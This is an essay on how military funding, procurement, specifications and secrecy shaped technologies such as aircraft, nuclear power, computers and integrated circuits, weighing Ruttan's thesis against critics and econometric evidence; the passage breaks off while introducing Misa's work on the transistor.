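# How military patronage shaped general-purpose technologies, and what that predicts for AI

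## What is military patronage, and how could it shape a technology?

Military patronage is support for a technology by armed forces or defence agencies, through research grants, purchases, specifications, standards or secrecy. In the twentieth century armed forces, above all those of the United States, paid for much of the early development of aircraft, nuclear reactors, digital computers and the internet, and civilians now depend on all four. Economists and historians disagree about whether this money made the technologies arrive sooner, fixed their design or shaped the safety practices that developed around them. The question has arisen again with artificial intelligence, because defence ministries now buy frontier models, the most capable current general AI models, from private companies.

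Military patronage can lead to civilian uses, which economists call spin-offs. The microwave oven, for example, came out of military research on radar. It changed little outside the kitchen, whereas electricity powers kitchens, factories and hospitals, and people keep inventing new uses for it. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, a concept that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave its standard form in 1995. Vernon Ruttan's *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity* (2008) lists the usual three features: the technology spreads across many industries, it keeps getting better and cheaper, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. The concept is broad enough that the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering.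 *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI meets all three conditions.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also explained why such technologies tend to be short of money early on. Their model draws on the history of semiconductors. A better chip lets the makers of cars and telephones improve their own products, but the chip maker collects only part of what they gain. Likewise, each new use of chips enlarges the market and helps pay for better ones, which benefit every other user. Firms don't count one another's gains when they set their budgets, so together they invest too little and too late. In the model, public money can fill the gap, whether or not it is military.

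### How a patron can act

The simplest way for a patron to shape a technology is to pay for research, which decides what problems get attention first. According to Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), a lecture on his book of the same title, the US Army Signal Corps was by 1953 paying for about half of the transistor development at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm.

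Military purchases of early output lower later costs through the learning curve, the tendency of unit cost to fall by a roughly constant share each time total output doubles. If that share is 20 per cent, the *n*th unit costs *n*^(−0.32) times as much as the first, and the thousandth costs about a ninth as much. Armies will often buy the expensive early units when no civilian customer would. As late as 1960, defence and related agencies accounted for almost 80 per cent of American semiconductor sales. They also practised "second sourcing", keeping more than one supplier for a part, which in Ruttan's account spread know-how and let new firms enter the market. Draca (2013) adds that high-technology defence orders could lead firms to take on more ambitious projects than civilian buyers ask for.

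A specification shapes a product more directly, because it states what the product must do. One example is *Alvin*, the American research submarine that later helped to find life around deep-sea vents. In her history of American oceanography, Naomi Oreskes found that the US Navy wanted *Alvin* for salvaging sunken submarines and studying how sound travels underwater, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. Most histories credit scientific curiosity instead. Scientists got the vessel for their own research only after three years of strategic missions.

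Standards apply to every supplier at once and can outlast any contract. Nineteenth-century American armouries worked towards guns with interchangeable parts, so that soldiers could replace broken pieces in the field. This required everyone who made the pieces to use uniform dimensions. Secrecy limits who can learn from the work. *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge's 2023 review of the same Oreskes book, describes how Navy classification of seafloor data slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics, because those who held the data could not discuss them with other geologists. Some oceanographers got round the rules by blurring their maps before showing them to colleagues without clearance.

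Lastly, a patron trains people, who take their skills and habits with them when they leave. In 1946, staff from a Navy codebreaking unit founded in St Paul one of the first American computer companies, Engineering Research Associates.

### Speed, design and safety are different effects

If an air force orders a thousand engines that a manufacturer has already designed for airlines, the order changes the price and the airlines get the same engine earlier. The military changes the design if it insists on an engine that fits inside a narrow fighter, and airlines later build on that engine because the factories and trained mechanics for it already exist. Economists call the persistence of such an early choice lock-in. Experience, investment and standards have built up around the choice, so switching costs more than staying. The air force might also make its squadrons report every engine failure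 to a central office, and the airlines might copy the practice. That would change safety culture, the shared habits and rules by which an organisation notices, reports and prevents dangerous failures, whatever the engine's design or date.

The effects of military patronage can work against one another. Money may bring a technology forward by ten years, but in a form that civilians would not have chosen, and secrecy may keep accident reports unpublished. Speed depends mostly on how much money there is and how long it lasts, so a rich ministry of agriculture would speed up a technology as well as an army would. Design and safety also depend on who the patron is, since an army wants different things from an airline and tolerates different losses.

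### Ruttan's case that the money brought things forward

The best-known argument about speed comes from Ruttan, an agricultural economist at the University of Minnesota who said he came to the subject reluctantly. In his 2001 textbook, he had found that government was behind almost every general-purpose technology in which the United States led the world. While preparing talks about the book, he noticed how often the part of government involved was the military.

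Ruttan's 2006 book covers six cases: interchangeable parts and mass production, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and the space industries. For each, he draws the history from existing scholarship, then asks what would have happened without military research and, above all, without military purchases. He generally concludes that commercial development would have come substantially later, though the strength of this claim varies by case. Ruttan (2005) judged in *Military Procurement and Technology Development* that commercial aircraft would have developed much more slowly between the wars, but left open whether a mature propeller airliner such as the Douglas DC-3 would have flown before the Second World War. For the internet, he suggested a delay of perhaps a decade or more.

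His boldest claim is that nuclear power would not have developed at all without the military. He argued that only the fear of a German bomb could have persuaded the US government to pay for the Manhattan Project. Without a weapons programme, the United States would not have built plants to enrich uranium, and without enriched uranium, a nuclear navy and a civilian reactor industry were both unlikely. A critic can check each of these steps, whereas his other cases rest more on a general sense that nobody else had money on that scale.

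Ruttan called the military technologies "inordinately expensive" and observed that in most cases nobody had worked out whether they were worth the cost, even to the military.

Ruttan also doubted that the armed forces would produce another general-purpose technology for decades, because defence procurement had fallen to less than half its 1985 peak and they had turned to short-term tactical needs. He thought private firms would not produce one either, because they can rarely wait ten or twenty years for a return on their capital. His hope was biotechnology, which civilian public agencies had funded. AI has since turned out to be a general-purpose technology, and private companies paid for the frontier models, so he was wrong about private firms. AI's early history fits his historical account better, because the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), had supported AI research since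 the early 1960s. Ruttan admitted that in the mid-1970s he would have seen little commercial promise in that research.

### What the critics said

Robert Higgs, an economist at the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in a 2006 review that Ruttan seemed to have picked his six fields because he already knew that government had mattered in them. The review is reprinted in Mises Wire's *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*. This is a serious fault, because testing whether military money produces general-purpose technologies also requires cases where the money produced none and cases where the technology came without the money. Jurgen Brauer's *Is war necessary for economic growth?* (2007), a review in a journal that he co-edited, supplies some of both. Brauer wrote that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, had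 yielded no general-purpose technology. The shipping container and modern pharmaceuticals, which Ruttan left out, were of great use to the armed forces but, by Brauer's account, did not start there. Brauer also doubted that nuclear power belonged on Ruttan's list, given that it supplied 20 per cent of American electricity in 2004 and 8 per cent of all energy.

Brauer thought the evidence was thin even for the six cases. About three and a half of the ten pages in the chapter on mass production try to show that the army's gun contracts brought it about. Yet Dutch shipbuilders kept stores of interchangeable parts in the 1600s, and clockmakers used them in the 1700s. Aviation had private patrons too. Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?*, a blog review of the aircraft chapter, cites the Guggenheim fund, whose laboratory at the California Institute of Technology received more requests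 from nearby aircraft makers than it could handle.

Ruttan and his critics disagree more fundamentally about which counterfactual to consider. Ruttan asks what would have happened without the military money. His critics ask what the same money and engineers would have done elsewhere, which is the opportunity cost of the military programme. In the case of the internet, Brauer notes that the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, inherited some of ARPA's network research in the 1980s, and he asks why it could not have had the money in the late 1950s. The programme was inspired by Joseph Licklider's vision of people working interactively with computers, which he had published in 1960, two years before ARPA hired him. Brauer finds it inconceivable that Licklider would have given up that vision for lack of a military employer.

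This reply works against the claim that only the military could have developed these technologies, but it is weaker as history, because Congress would have had to approve a civilian programme of that size. Ruttan reviewed attempts since the mid-1960s to set up civilian technology programmes and found that, outside agriculture and health, they had great difficulty surviving politically. Higgs concedes nearly the same thing when he says that the military's role matters only because Washington has always raised its largest research sums for defence. Ruttan's thesis therefore survives as a claim about American budgets. Large, long-term public funding brought these technologies forward, and for most of the century such funding was available in the defence budget.

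How far military patronage moved technology forward, and at what net cost, remains unsettled. Ruttan believed that rigorous statistical evidence of this did not exist and perhaps could not, and he preferred careful narrative. Higgs answered that even a careful narrative cannot show whether the whole expenditure paid off, because that is a question about quantities. Ruttan granted that the military programmes had imposed very heavy opportunity costs on the American economy.

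### Did the money redirect physics?

Historians of science had a parallel argument some years earlier about the content of research. No one doubted the scale of the patronage. By the late 1940s the US government was spending about a billion dollars a year on research and development, mainly through the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, and defence-related agencies remained the principal patrons of civilian science until 1957. The physicists Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security* that a high proportion of their colleagues' working hours had been related to national security for fifteen years.

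Paul Forman argued in a 1987 article on quantum electronics (the field that produced the laser) that military money had redirected American physics towards techniques and devices the military could use, while physicists went on believing that they were following their own curiosity. Daniel Kevles disagreed in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990). He argued that physics flourished and became more varied under defence patronage, with growth in particle physics as well as in microelectronics and other branches that bore directly on weapons. He also objected that money could only have pushed physics off course if physics had a proper course. In his view, physics was what physicists did with the support they had.

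Both thought that defence money affected which parts of physics grew. They disagreed about whether to call the result a distortion, which depends on how physics would have developed without that money, and nobody can observe that.

Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, note that older histories often read like a version of Faust, in which science sells its soul, but that newer studies find much more variety. Patrons did not always get what they wanted. One military-funded project interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders cared to believe. Game theory, which analysts developed to study war, became a tool for peace research and evolutionary biology.

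Oreskes offers unusually concrete evidence for the opposite view. For several decades the Office of Naval Research was the only patron of American oceanography. It wanted to know about the thermocline, the layer where sea temperature changes quickly with depth, because that layer interferes with sonar. Its interest led to a major theory of deep-ocean circulation, a subject almost everyone else had ignored. Marine biology had no such use, and oceanographers neglected it, including the harm that naval technology might do to sea life. When some of them later proposed to measure ocean warming by sending loud pulses of sound through the water, they could not answer critics who asked how this would affect marine mammals. We can see the Navy's influence by comparing a question it paid for with one it did not, without a theory of what pure oceanography would have been.

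Scientists often joked about presenting pure research as naval work to win money. Watkins and Ohnesorge point to Oreskes's finding that scientists later did the reverse, describing naval work as pure research. Their sincere recollection that the Navy left them alone is therefore poor evidence that it did.

### Four tests of influence

These disputes suggest four main questions for determining whether a patron shaped a technology's design or safety habits, or only funded what engineers would have done anyway.

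1. Did the patron specify the feature? A requirement in a contract or a memo from the time counts for more than an interview thirty years later.
2. Did developers drop a workable alternative? If nobody had another design that worked, the patron had little to choose between.
3. Did the feature survive in civilian use? If it vanished as soon as civilians were the main customers, the influence was real but temporary. If it lasted, that may be lock-in, or the feature may simply have been good.
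4. Did countries with other patrons choose differently? If they all arrived at the same design, physics or cost is the likelier cause, although countries also copy one another.

Brauer's most daring suggestion shows how the questions work together. He proposes that military money may have locked the world into aeroplanes when airships might have served passengers better. Airships were a real alternative, since Zeppelin's had carried some 40,000 people by 1914. The war then favoured the aeroplane, because searchlights and guns made airships easy to destroy, and the aeroplane's dominance has lasted in civilian use. But Brauer names no military requirement that passengers should fly in aeroplanes, and the comparison between countries counts against his suggestion. Germany, which had the strongest airship industry in the world, kept a passenger airship service going until the *Hindenburg* burned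 in 1937 with civilians on board, but its airlines had been flying aeroplanes all along. By then the aeroplane was also much faster than the airship.

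## Does defence research money change what gets invented, or only how much?

Ruttan doubted that anyone could measure statistically what military money had done for technology. Economists have since measured parts of it, using patents, payrolls and contract records. Their results bear on both the amount of invention and its direction, which can change separately. If defence money raises a country's output from 1,000 patents a year to 1,200 and every field grows by a fifth, only the amount has changed, whereas doubling radar's share of an unchanged total changes only the direction.

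The effect of defence funding is hard to isolate, mainly because agencies look for capable firms in promising fields, and such firms might have flourished anyway. To separate cause from correlation, researchers need funding that rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the recipients' prospects, or a good proxy for what would have happened without the funding.

### Does public money replace private research?

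A firm that had planned to spend ten million dollars on a new alloy may let the air force pay for it and keep its own money, which economists call crowding out. If this were common, defence funding would raise total research spending by much less than the amount of the funding. But a contract may also lead a firm to spend more of its own money, for instance because it now has a laboratory and hopes for a production order.

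Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war*, looked for both effects in data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France. They used predicted changes in defence research spending to isolate government funding that had little to do with an industry's own prospects. Defence spending suits this purpose because it tends to depend more on wars and elections than on the state of, say, the chemical industry.

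They found that when government-financed research rose by 10 per cent, firms raised their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent on average, an effect called crowding in. If the government pays for $100 million of an industry's research and firms pay for $200 million, another $10 million from the government would bring another $10 million to $12 million from the firms. Firms in the same industry abroad also did more research, and the extra private research made firms more productive.

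This result is about the amount of research, measured by spending rather than inventions. It weakens the objection that military programmes merely displaced private effort, at least within the industries that received the money. It does not settle the question of opportunity cost that Ruttan's critics raised, because an estimate for the aircraft industry would miss any loss to the industries its new engineers left.

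### Wartime contracts and post-war patents

The best evidence on the direction of invention comes from the Second World War, when the US government created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to put scientists to work on military problems. The office placed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth about $7.4 billion in 2020 dollars, and more than doubled government spending on scientific research. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, gathered the contracts from archives and linked them to the full record of US patents.

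Gross and Sampat compared technologies that had received a lot of money from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) with those that had received little, American patenting with patenting abroad, and heavily funded counties with lightly funded ones. By 1970, US patenting in the fields the OSRD had backed was more than 50 per cent higher than in Britain and France, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). Gross and Sampat concluded that the wartime money had permanently shifted American invention towards those fields.

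In the places and fields with the most OSRD money, patenting surged during the war, fell back to its pre-war level when the war ended, and then began a long climb. Paying for patents would explain the surge and the slump but not the later climb, which Gross and Sampat attribute to agglomeration, the tendency of firms, laboratories and skilled people to settle where others like them already are. Most of the climb took place in counties that had been strong in the same technologies before the war, so the contracts widened an existing lead. In electronics and communications manufacturing, places with twice as many OSRD patents in the 1940s had 60 to 65 per cent higher employment in the 1970s.

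The comparison with Britain and France cannot, on its own, separate the effect of the wartime contracts from that of later defence spending. By 1970 those contracts were about 25 years old, and American defence agencies had kept buying electronics on a vast scale in the meantime. This matters little for whether military patronage in general redirected invention, but it makes the comparison much weaker evidence that a short burst of spending would do the same.

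### The space race made industries bigger but no more productive

Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied the race to the Moon, on which the United States spent more than 0.7 per cent of its GDP at the peak. NASA is a civilian agency, so their study covers a national mission rather than the armed forces, but Boeing, Grumman and several of NASA's other large contractors also built military aircraft.

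NASA chose contractors who were already good at what it needed. To avoid relying on NASA's choices, Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, took their list of space technologies from declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme. They searched American patents from before 1958 for text similar to those reports, to find which industries in which counties happened to be working on relevant technologies before anyone planned to go to the Moon. They then followed 19 industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992, and tested whether space industries in the counties with similar early patents pulled ahead of the same industries elsewhere and of other industries nearby. These space industries showed no sign of a lead before 1958. Adding controls for local military spending hardly changed the results.

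In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview with both economists, Kantor said the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to the others. Other industries in the same counties had no measurable gains, and neither did neighbouring counties. Firms hired more people and produced more, but even by 1992 they were not producing more from the same labour and capital. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to output. Government spending usually adds 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches.

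Kantor thinks NASA combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development" of them, and that basic science would have spread further than an engineering project. He may be right, but OSRD's research was also applied, and its effects lasted for decades. The two teams' results may differ partly because they measured different things. Both found lasting growth in the funded industries, but Gross and Sampat also counted patents, while Kantor and Whalley looked for gains in productivity, which is harder to raise and to observe. Kantor and Whalley had to calculate productivity from revenue, so if a better circuit also became cheaper, its buyers' gain would not appear in the maker's figures.

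They also left out NASA's spending at universities and in its own laboratories, where more of the basic research took place, so they call their estimate of spillovers a lower bound. Comparing counties also misses any benefit that reaches every county equally. Economy-wide models can include such benefits, but they depend on more assumptions about how the economy works. *Space exploration and economic growth* describes one in which the space activity of the 1960s and 1970s raised real GDP by 2.2 per cent on average after 20 years.

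### Who should choose the topic?

In all these cases the money came with instructions. A recent reform at the US Air Force makes it possible to separate their effects, because for a time the service ran two competitions side by side, one where it specified what it wanted and one where it let the firms decide.

Conventional and "open" topics both belonged to the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which American agencies give small firms contracts for early-stage research. In a conventional topic, the Air Force describes the product it wants, in one case a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In an open topic, which the Air Force introduced in May 2018, the call gives no direction about the technology. A firm is meant to take something it is developing for private customers, work out how the Air Force might use it,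 and look for a unit that might buy it. First-phase open awards were worth about $50,000 and lasted three months, whereas conventional awards were worth $150,000 and lasted nine.

For *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) obtained the scores of both winning and losing proposals. Three evaluators had independently scored each proposal on technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force added up the scores and funded proposals from the top until the money ran out. A typical open competition drew about 275 proposals and funded nearly half. If it funded 130, the firm ranked 130th got an award and the firm ranked 131st got nothing, although the evaluators might easily have ranked them the other way round on another day. If the 130th firm does better afterwards, the award is the most likely reason.

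A single pair proves nothing, so Howell and colleagues pooled the competitions and used a regression discontinuity design. They estimated how much firms' later success jumps at the cut-off, allowing for a gradual trend with rank on either side and giving more weight to firms near it. This method fails if someone can push a favoured firm over the cut-off, but that would have been hard here. No evaluator controlled the total, and 81 per cent of applicants had at least one mark on the opposite side of the cut-off from their total. Firms just above and just below the cut-off were also similar in age, size and previous patents.

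The main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an SBIR award. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023. The table gives the effect of winning in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Average for all applicants | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 (could be chance) |
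| Venture capital | 9.2% | +11.8 | −0.6 (could be chance) |
| Any patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 (weak evidence) |
| Patent of high originality | 3.6% | +7.0 | −1.4 (could be chance) |
| At least two further SBIR awards | 3.1% | −0.7 (no effect) | +9.3 (weak evidence) |

Suppose the Air Force gives open awards to 100 firms near the cut-off, at a total cost of $5 million. By the estimate in the first row, about 11 more of them will win an ordinary defence contract than if all 100 had narrowly lost, at a cost of about $440,000 per additional defence supplier (5,000,000 ÷ 11.4). A hundred conventional awards cost $15 million and bring no measurable increase in suppliers, although about nine more of the firms win at least two further SBIR awards.

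These prices leave out the second-phase awards, which average about $830,000 and go to some of the winners, and the cost of running the competitions. They are also rough, because the p-value for the contract estimate, 0.019, implies a range of about 2 to 21 extra suppliers per hundred awards. The price of each extra supplier could therefore be anywhere between $240,000 and $2.5 million.

The patent row measures the amount of invention, while originality measures its direction in a narrow sense. The originality score is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of a patent's citations in each technology class. A patent that cites only one class scores 0, and one that cites four classes equally scores 0.75. Open winners were therefore more likely to combine ideas from distant fields. The score doesn't show whether their work moved towards weapons or away from them.

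Better applicants do not seem to explain the difference between the two programmes. About 10 per cent of open applicants already had venture capital, against 2 per cent of conventional applicants, but the difference between the programmes hardly changed when Howell and colleagues controlled for age, size and technology. They also found that among 507 firms that had applied for conventional topics before trying an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points.

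A comparison within the conventional programme, going back to 2003, is even more telling. Howell and colleagues judged how loose each topic was by how much its proposals differed from one another. Winning an award in the loosest third of topics raised a firm's chance of a later patent by 6 to 7 percentage points more than winning one in a tightly specified topic. Tight specification seems to have discouraged patenting outright. Howell had earlier found strong positive effects from the Department of Energy's SBIR grants, which have broad topics (for example, "rare earth elements and critical minerals"). Breadth may not fully explain those effects, because the energy programme also has more newcomers among its winners, but a military patron that asks broad questions may get much the same results as a civilian one.

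Howell and colleagues call the extra repeat awards "lock-in", but here the term means only that a firm comes to rely on small research contracts for its income. Officials call such firms "SBIR mills".

The evidence is limited because the main sample had 328 conventional competitions but only six open ones. A later contract could also be for a different technology from the one originally proposed. A coating that reaches an aircraft through a subcontract with a large manufacturer might not be counted at all, which would make the conventional programme look worse than it was. Two of the four researchers also had ties to the customer. Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell was an unpaid government employee for the purposes of the research. Finally, results from small first-phase awards don't show how to buy something like a submarine, for which the navy has to specify the dimensions.

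Even so, the conventional awards were three times as large, and should have led to more invention if only the amount of money mattered. What the Air Force asked for affected how much firms invented as well as what they invented.

Letting applicants propose their own projects does not always lead to civilian technology. Anduril, the open programme's best-known recipient, is a start-up that builds drones and other military systems. It got its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in defence contracts by the end of 2023. The Air Force had not specified what Anduril should build, but the company had planned to sell to the military from the start.

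### Why design and safety do not appear in these numbers

None of the four teams recorded how a product worked or how often it failed. A patent count gives every patent equal weight, and a patent's technology class identifies only its field. Payrolls and contracts contain even less detail about the product. Suppose two firms win open awards to adapt a delivery drone for the Air Force. One adds a second flight computer so that the drone can land safely if the first fails. The other removes the spare computer to carry a heavier load. Both patent their changes, raise venture capital and win a defence contract. Howell and colleagues' data would not distinguish between the two firms.

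## Did military money decide how computers were designed?

The American armed forces paid for many of the early computers, so computers are a good place to look for military influence on design. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) lists nineteen projects that produced electronic computers with government money, nearly all of it military, between 1945 and 1955.

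ENIAC calculated firing tables for the Army's artillery, and its operators had to rewire it for each new problem. While designing its successor, ENIAC's engineers and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory so that users can change the task without rewiring the machine. Almost every computer since has worked this way. The Army had not asked for this feature, but its patent lawyers helped the idea spread by ruling that von Neumann's report had circulated too widely for its basic ideas to be patented, which left anyone free to use them.

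British universities soon built stored-program computers too, although British military agencies doubted that computers would be of much use to them. *New Industries*, a chapter on semiconductors and computers in a study of large American public programmes, puts funding for several British projects at only $2.5 million between 1947 and 1957. The British projects had much less money than the American ones but produced the same basic machine, so engineering probably decided the design. However, British engineers had visited the American installations before they started, which weakens the comparison.

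### A flight simulator becomes an air defence system

Military needs are more likely to have shaped the design of Whirlwind. In 1944 the Navy wanted a flight trainer, and the job went to Jay Forrester, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to the Concord Oral History Program's *Dr. Jay Forrester* (1994). Forrester first considered an analog machine, in which voltages or turning shafts stand for quantities such as airspeed. By the summer of 1945 he had decided that analog parts were too slow and inaccurate, and by March 1946 he had persuaded the Navy to pay for a digital computer, as *Three from Whirlwind* recounts. The simulator stayed in the contract paperwork but no longer guided the design, according to *Whirlwind I (MIT, 1944-1959)*.

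The machine still had to be fast enough to keep up with a pilot. A payroll computer can run an hour late and still produce usable cheques, but a simulator that calculates an aircraft's response two seconds after the pilot moves the stick is useless, even if every figure is correct. Engineers call this real-time computing, where events outside the machine set the deadline for an answer. Forrester and Everett (1990) recalled in *The Whirlwind computer project* that they had aimed from the start at the performance and reliability that real-time control requires.

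This was expensive. Whirlwind cost $4 million to $5 million, when most of the other machines on Mowery's list cost less than $1 million. The Office of Naval Research lost patience, and the project nearly ended. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 saved it by bringing in money from the Air Force (Krzyzanowski, 2026, *Who Paid for Computing Technology?*). The Air Force needed to follow bombers on radar and direct fighters towards them. A bomber flying at 500 miles an hour covers more than eight miles in a minute, so even a correct position sends the fighter to the wrong place if it arrives a minute late. In April 1951 Whirlwind calculated interception courses successfully.

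Whirlwind's weak point was its memory, which stored each bit as a patch of electric charge inside a storage tube. The tubes needed constant refreshing and often failed. Forrester replaced them with tiny magnetic rings, called cores, threaded on a grid of wires. A ring magnetised in one direction stands for 1 and in the other for 0. To change a ring, the computer sends half the necessary current down one vertical wire and half along one horizontal wire, and only the ring where they cross gets enough to flip. With 32 wires each way, it can control 1,024 rings. To read a ring, the computer sets it to 0. If the ring held a 1, it flips and gives off a small pulse, and the computer then writes the 1 back. Core memory went into Whirlwind in August 1953 and roughly doubled its speed. It remained the standard fast memory for about twenty years.

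Air defence needed fast, reliable memory, and Air Force money gave Forrester time to develop a better kind, made of magnetic rings called cores. Nobody in the Air Force had asked for that design. Banks and insurers also wanted fast, reliable memory, so the fact that civilians used core memory for so long is poor evidence that its design was specifically military.

The Air Force developed its continental air defence system, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), from Whirlwind. Each computer contained about 49,000 vacuum tubes, any of which could burn out during an attack, so every centre had a second computer ready to take over. The system was obsolete by the time the Air Force fully deployed it in 1963, because its designers had planned for bombers and the Soviet Union now had intercontinental missiles.

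IBM built 56 of the machines. Its staff on the project grew from about 300 at the end of 1953 to more than 7,000 in 1958, and government contracts paid for about 60 per cent of its research and development during the 1950s. IBM put core memory into commercial computers such as the 704, and used its real-time experience to build SABRE, the seat-reservation system for American Airlines. Perry Crawford, who had urged Forrester to go digital, joined IBM in 1952 and identified airline bookings as a promising use. Like air defence, booking requires quick answers from changing data, because clerks in many cities are checking for free seats while customers wait. Others took their experience elsewhere. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) mentions Ken Olsen, who worked on SAGE and later founded Digital Equipment Corporation, the leading maker of minicomputers.

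### Edwards and the "closed world"

Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996) is the best-known argument that the Cold War shaped computers and the way Americans thought about them. Edwards argues that American strategists pictured the world as an enclosed space that the United States could watch and control. In *Eindämmung*, a short German piece on the book, he calls containment, the policy of stopping the spread of communism, the central metaphor for this view. SAGE put the idea into practice, with officers at screens following every aircraft that approached the continent. Computers made such central control look possible, and the military funded them because it wanted that control.

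Edwards traces SAGE to academic scientists and engineers rather than to generals, though military funding and world events spurred it on, according to *Paul Edwards*, the Computer History Museum's introduction to a talk he gave. Large parts of the Air Force would have preferred ADIS, the University of Michigan's analog update of the existing radar defences, as Rozee (2015) describes in *The Air Force Goes Digital*. ADIS suited the service's traditions, and many officers did not trust an untested digital computer.

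Edwards can point to ADIS as a real alternative that the Air Force dropped. Most accounts of military influence lack such an example. But the engineers had to persuade the Air Force to go digital, which undermines the idea that it dictated the choice. Computers also became digital in countries whose armed forces spent very little on them. Air defence is therefore a much better explanation for why large real-time digital systems existed in the 1950s, when few companies would have paid for one, than for why computers are digital. Edwards's wider claim, that SAGE changed what people thought computers were for, may well be right, but examining design features cannot settle it.

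### Who bought the first chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts several transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out how to manufacture them in quantity. Their companies paid for the work. The armed forces were also paying for miniaturisation at the time, but they funded other designs. The Army spent $26 million on "micromodules", the Navy tried thin films, and the Air Force pursued "molecular electronics", devices that would do a circuit's job without having a counterpart for each of its components. Slomovic (1988) notes in *Anteing Up* that the integrated circuit did not fit into any of these programmes.

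Military and space agencies did more for the chip by buying it. In 1962 NASA announced that the guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use chips, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. Apollo bought about 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, and by 1965 Minuteman had overtaken it as the largest buyer, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. The missile's guidance contractor alone bought $16 million worth that year, according to Electronics World (1965), or about a fifth of the American market. The yearly figures below come from *New Industries* and include purchases by NASA and other federal agencies as well as the armed forces.

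| Year | Average price of a chip | Government share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1963 | $31.00 | 94% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1965 | $8.33 | 72% |
| 1966 | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1967 | $3.32 | 43% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

The shares for the first three years are estimates. Another series, which Mowery reproduces, has 55 per cent for 1965 but shows the same pattern. The government's share of semiconductors as a whole was never as high. It was 48 per cent in 1960, according to the Commerce Department figures in Slomovic's paper, not the almost 80 per cent that Ruttan gave.

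Government buying brought civilians cheap chips less than a year sooner, if chip prices followed a learning curve. Dividing sales revenue by price gives a total of about 240 million chips sold by the end of 1968. The average price fell by about 23 per cent each time that total doubled, which is consistent with the cost reductions of 20 to 30 per cent per doubling that semiconductor firms reported. If the government had bought no chips and everyone else had bought the same number, the same curve gives a price of about $14 in 1965 and $2.90 in 1968.

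That is surely too short, because civilian customers would have bought fewer chips at higher prices, and in 1962 they bought none. Nobody knows how long it would have been before a computer company paid $50 for a chip. Still, the calculation suggests that the government mattered most in the first two or three years, and that by 1968 the civilian market was large enough to bring prices down by itself.

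### What the armed forces wanted from a chip

The military's first priorities for electronics were reliability and low weight. A 1952 study found that 60 per cent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of trouble with vacuum tubes. Transistors were much more reliable, but a missile had thousands of them, and many failures occurred in the connections between parts. If a system has 10,000 connections, each with one chance in 100,000 of failing during a flight, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10 per cent. Chips removed most of those connections and saved weight and power. Computer makers had the same trouble with connections, so the military's need for reliability pushed the design in a direction that civilians also wanted.

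Military influence is clearer in the choice of silicon. Early transistors used germanium, which was easier to purify but worked only within a limited range of temperatures. The armed forces needed transistors that could withstand more heat, and Texas Instruments set out to supply them. When it began selling silicon transistors in 1954, they cost $23.95 each, against $3.56 for germanium ones, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. Few civilian customers had a reason to pay nearly seven times as much. Kilby also made his first integrated circuit from germanium, but the Air Force then gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop the idea in silicon.

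Here the military specified silicon when a workable alternative, germanium, was on sale. Almost all chips today are made of silicon, but the reason has little to do with missiles. Silicon readily forms a layer of insulating oxide, which manufacturers use to build up circuits on its surface, and germanium is much worse at this. Even so, silicon production did not overtake germanium until 1966. Military buyers probably brought the change forward by some years and paid for much of the early learning, but it is hard to believe that chip makers would have stayed with germanium without them.

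The armed forces also insisted on second sourcing, in which another company makes a copy of a chip, and Ruttan credited this with spreading know-how. The copy had to be electronically and functionally identical to the original, so rivals had to exchange designs and share manufacturing methods. Second sourcing became normal practice in the industry, and when the microprocessor appeared in the 1970s, commercial customers wanted it too, so that they would not depend on one manufacturer. European defence ministries, by contrast, gave most of their contracts to established suppliers. The countries differed more in the structure of their chip industries than in the chips themselves.

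### Misa on the transistor

Thomas Misa similarly argued in a 1985 essay, *Military Needs, Commercial Realities, and the Development of the Transistor*, that the armed forces, above all the Army Signal Corps, had helped steer the transistor's development as well as speed it up.

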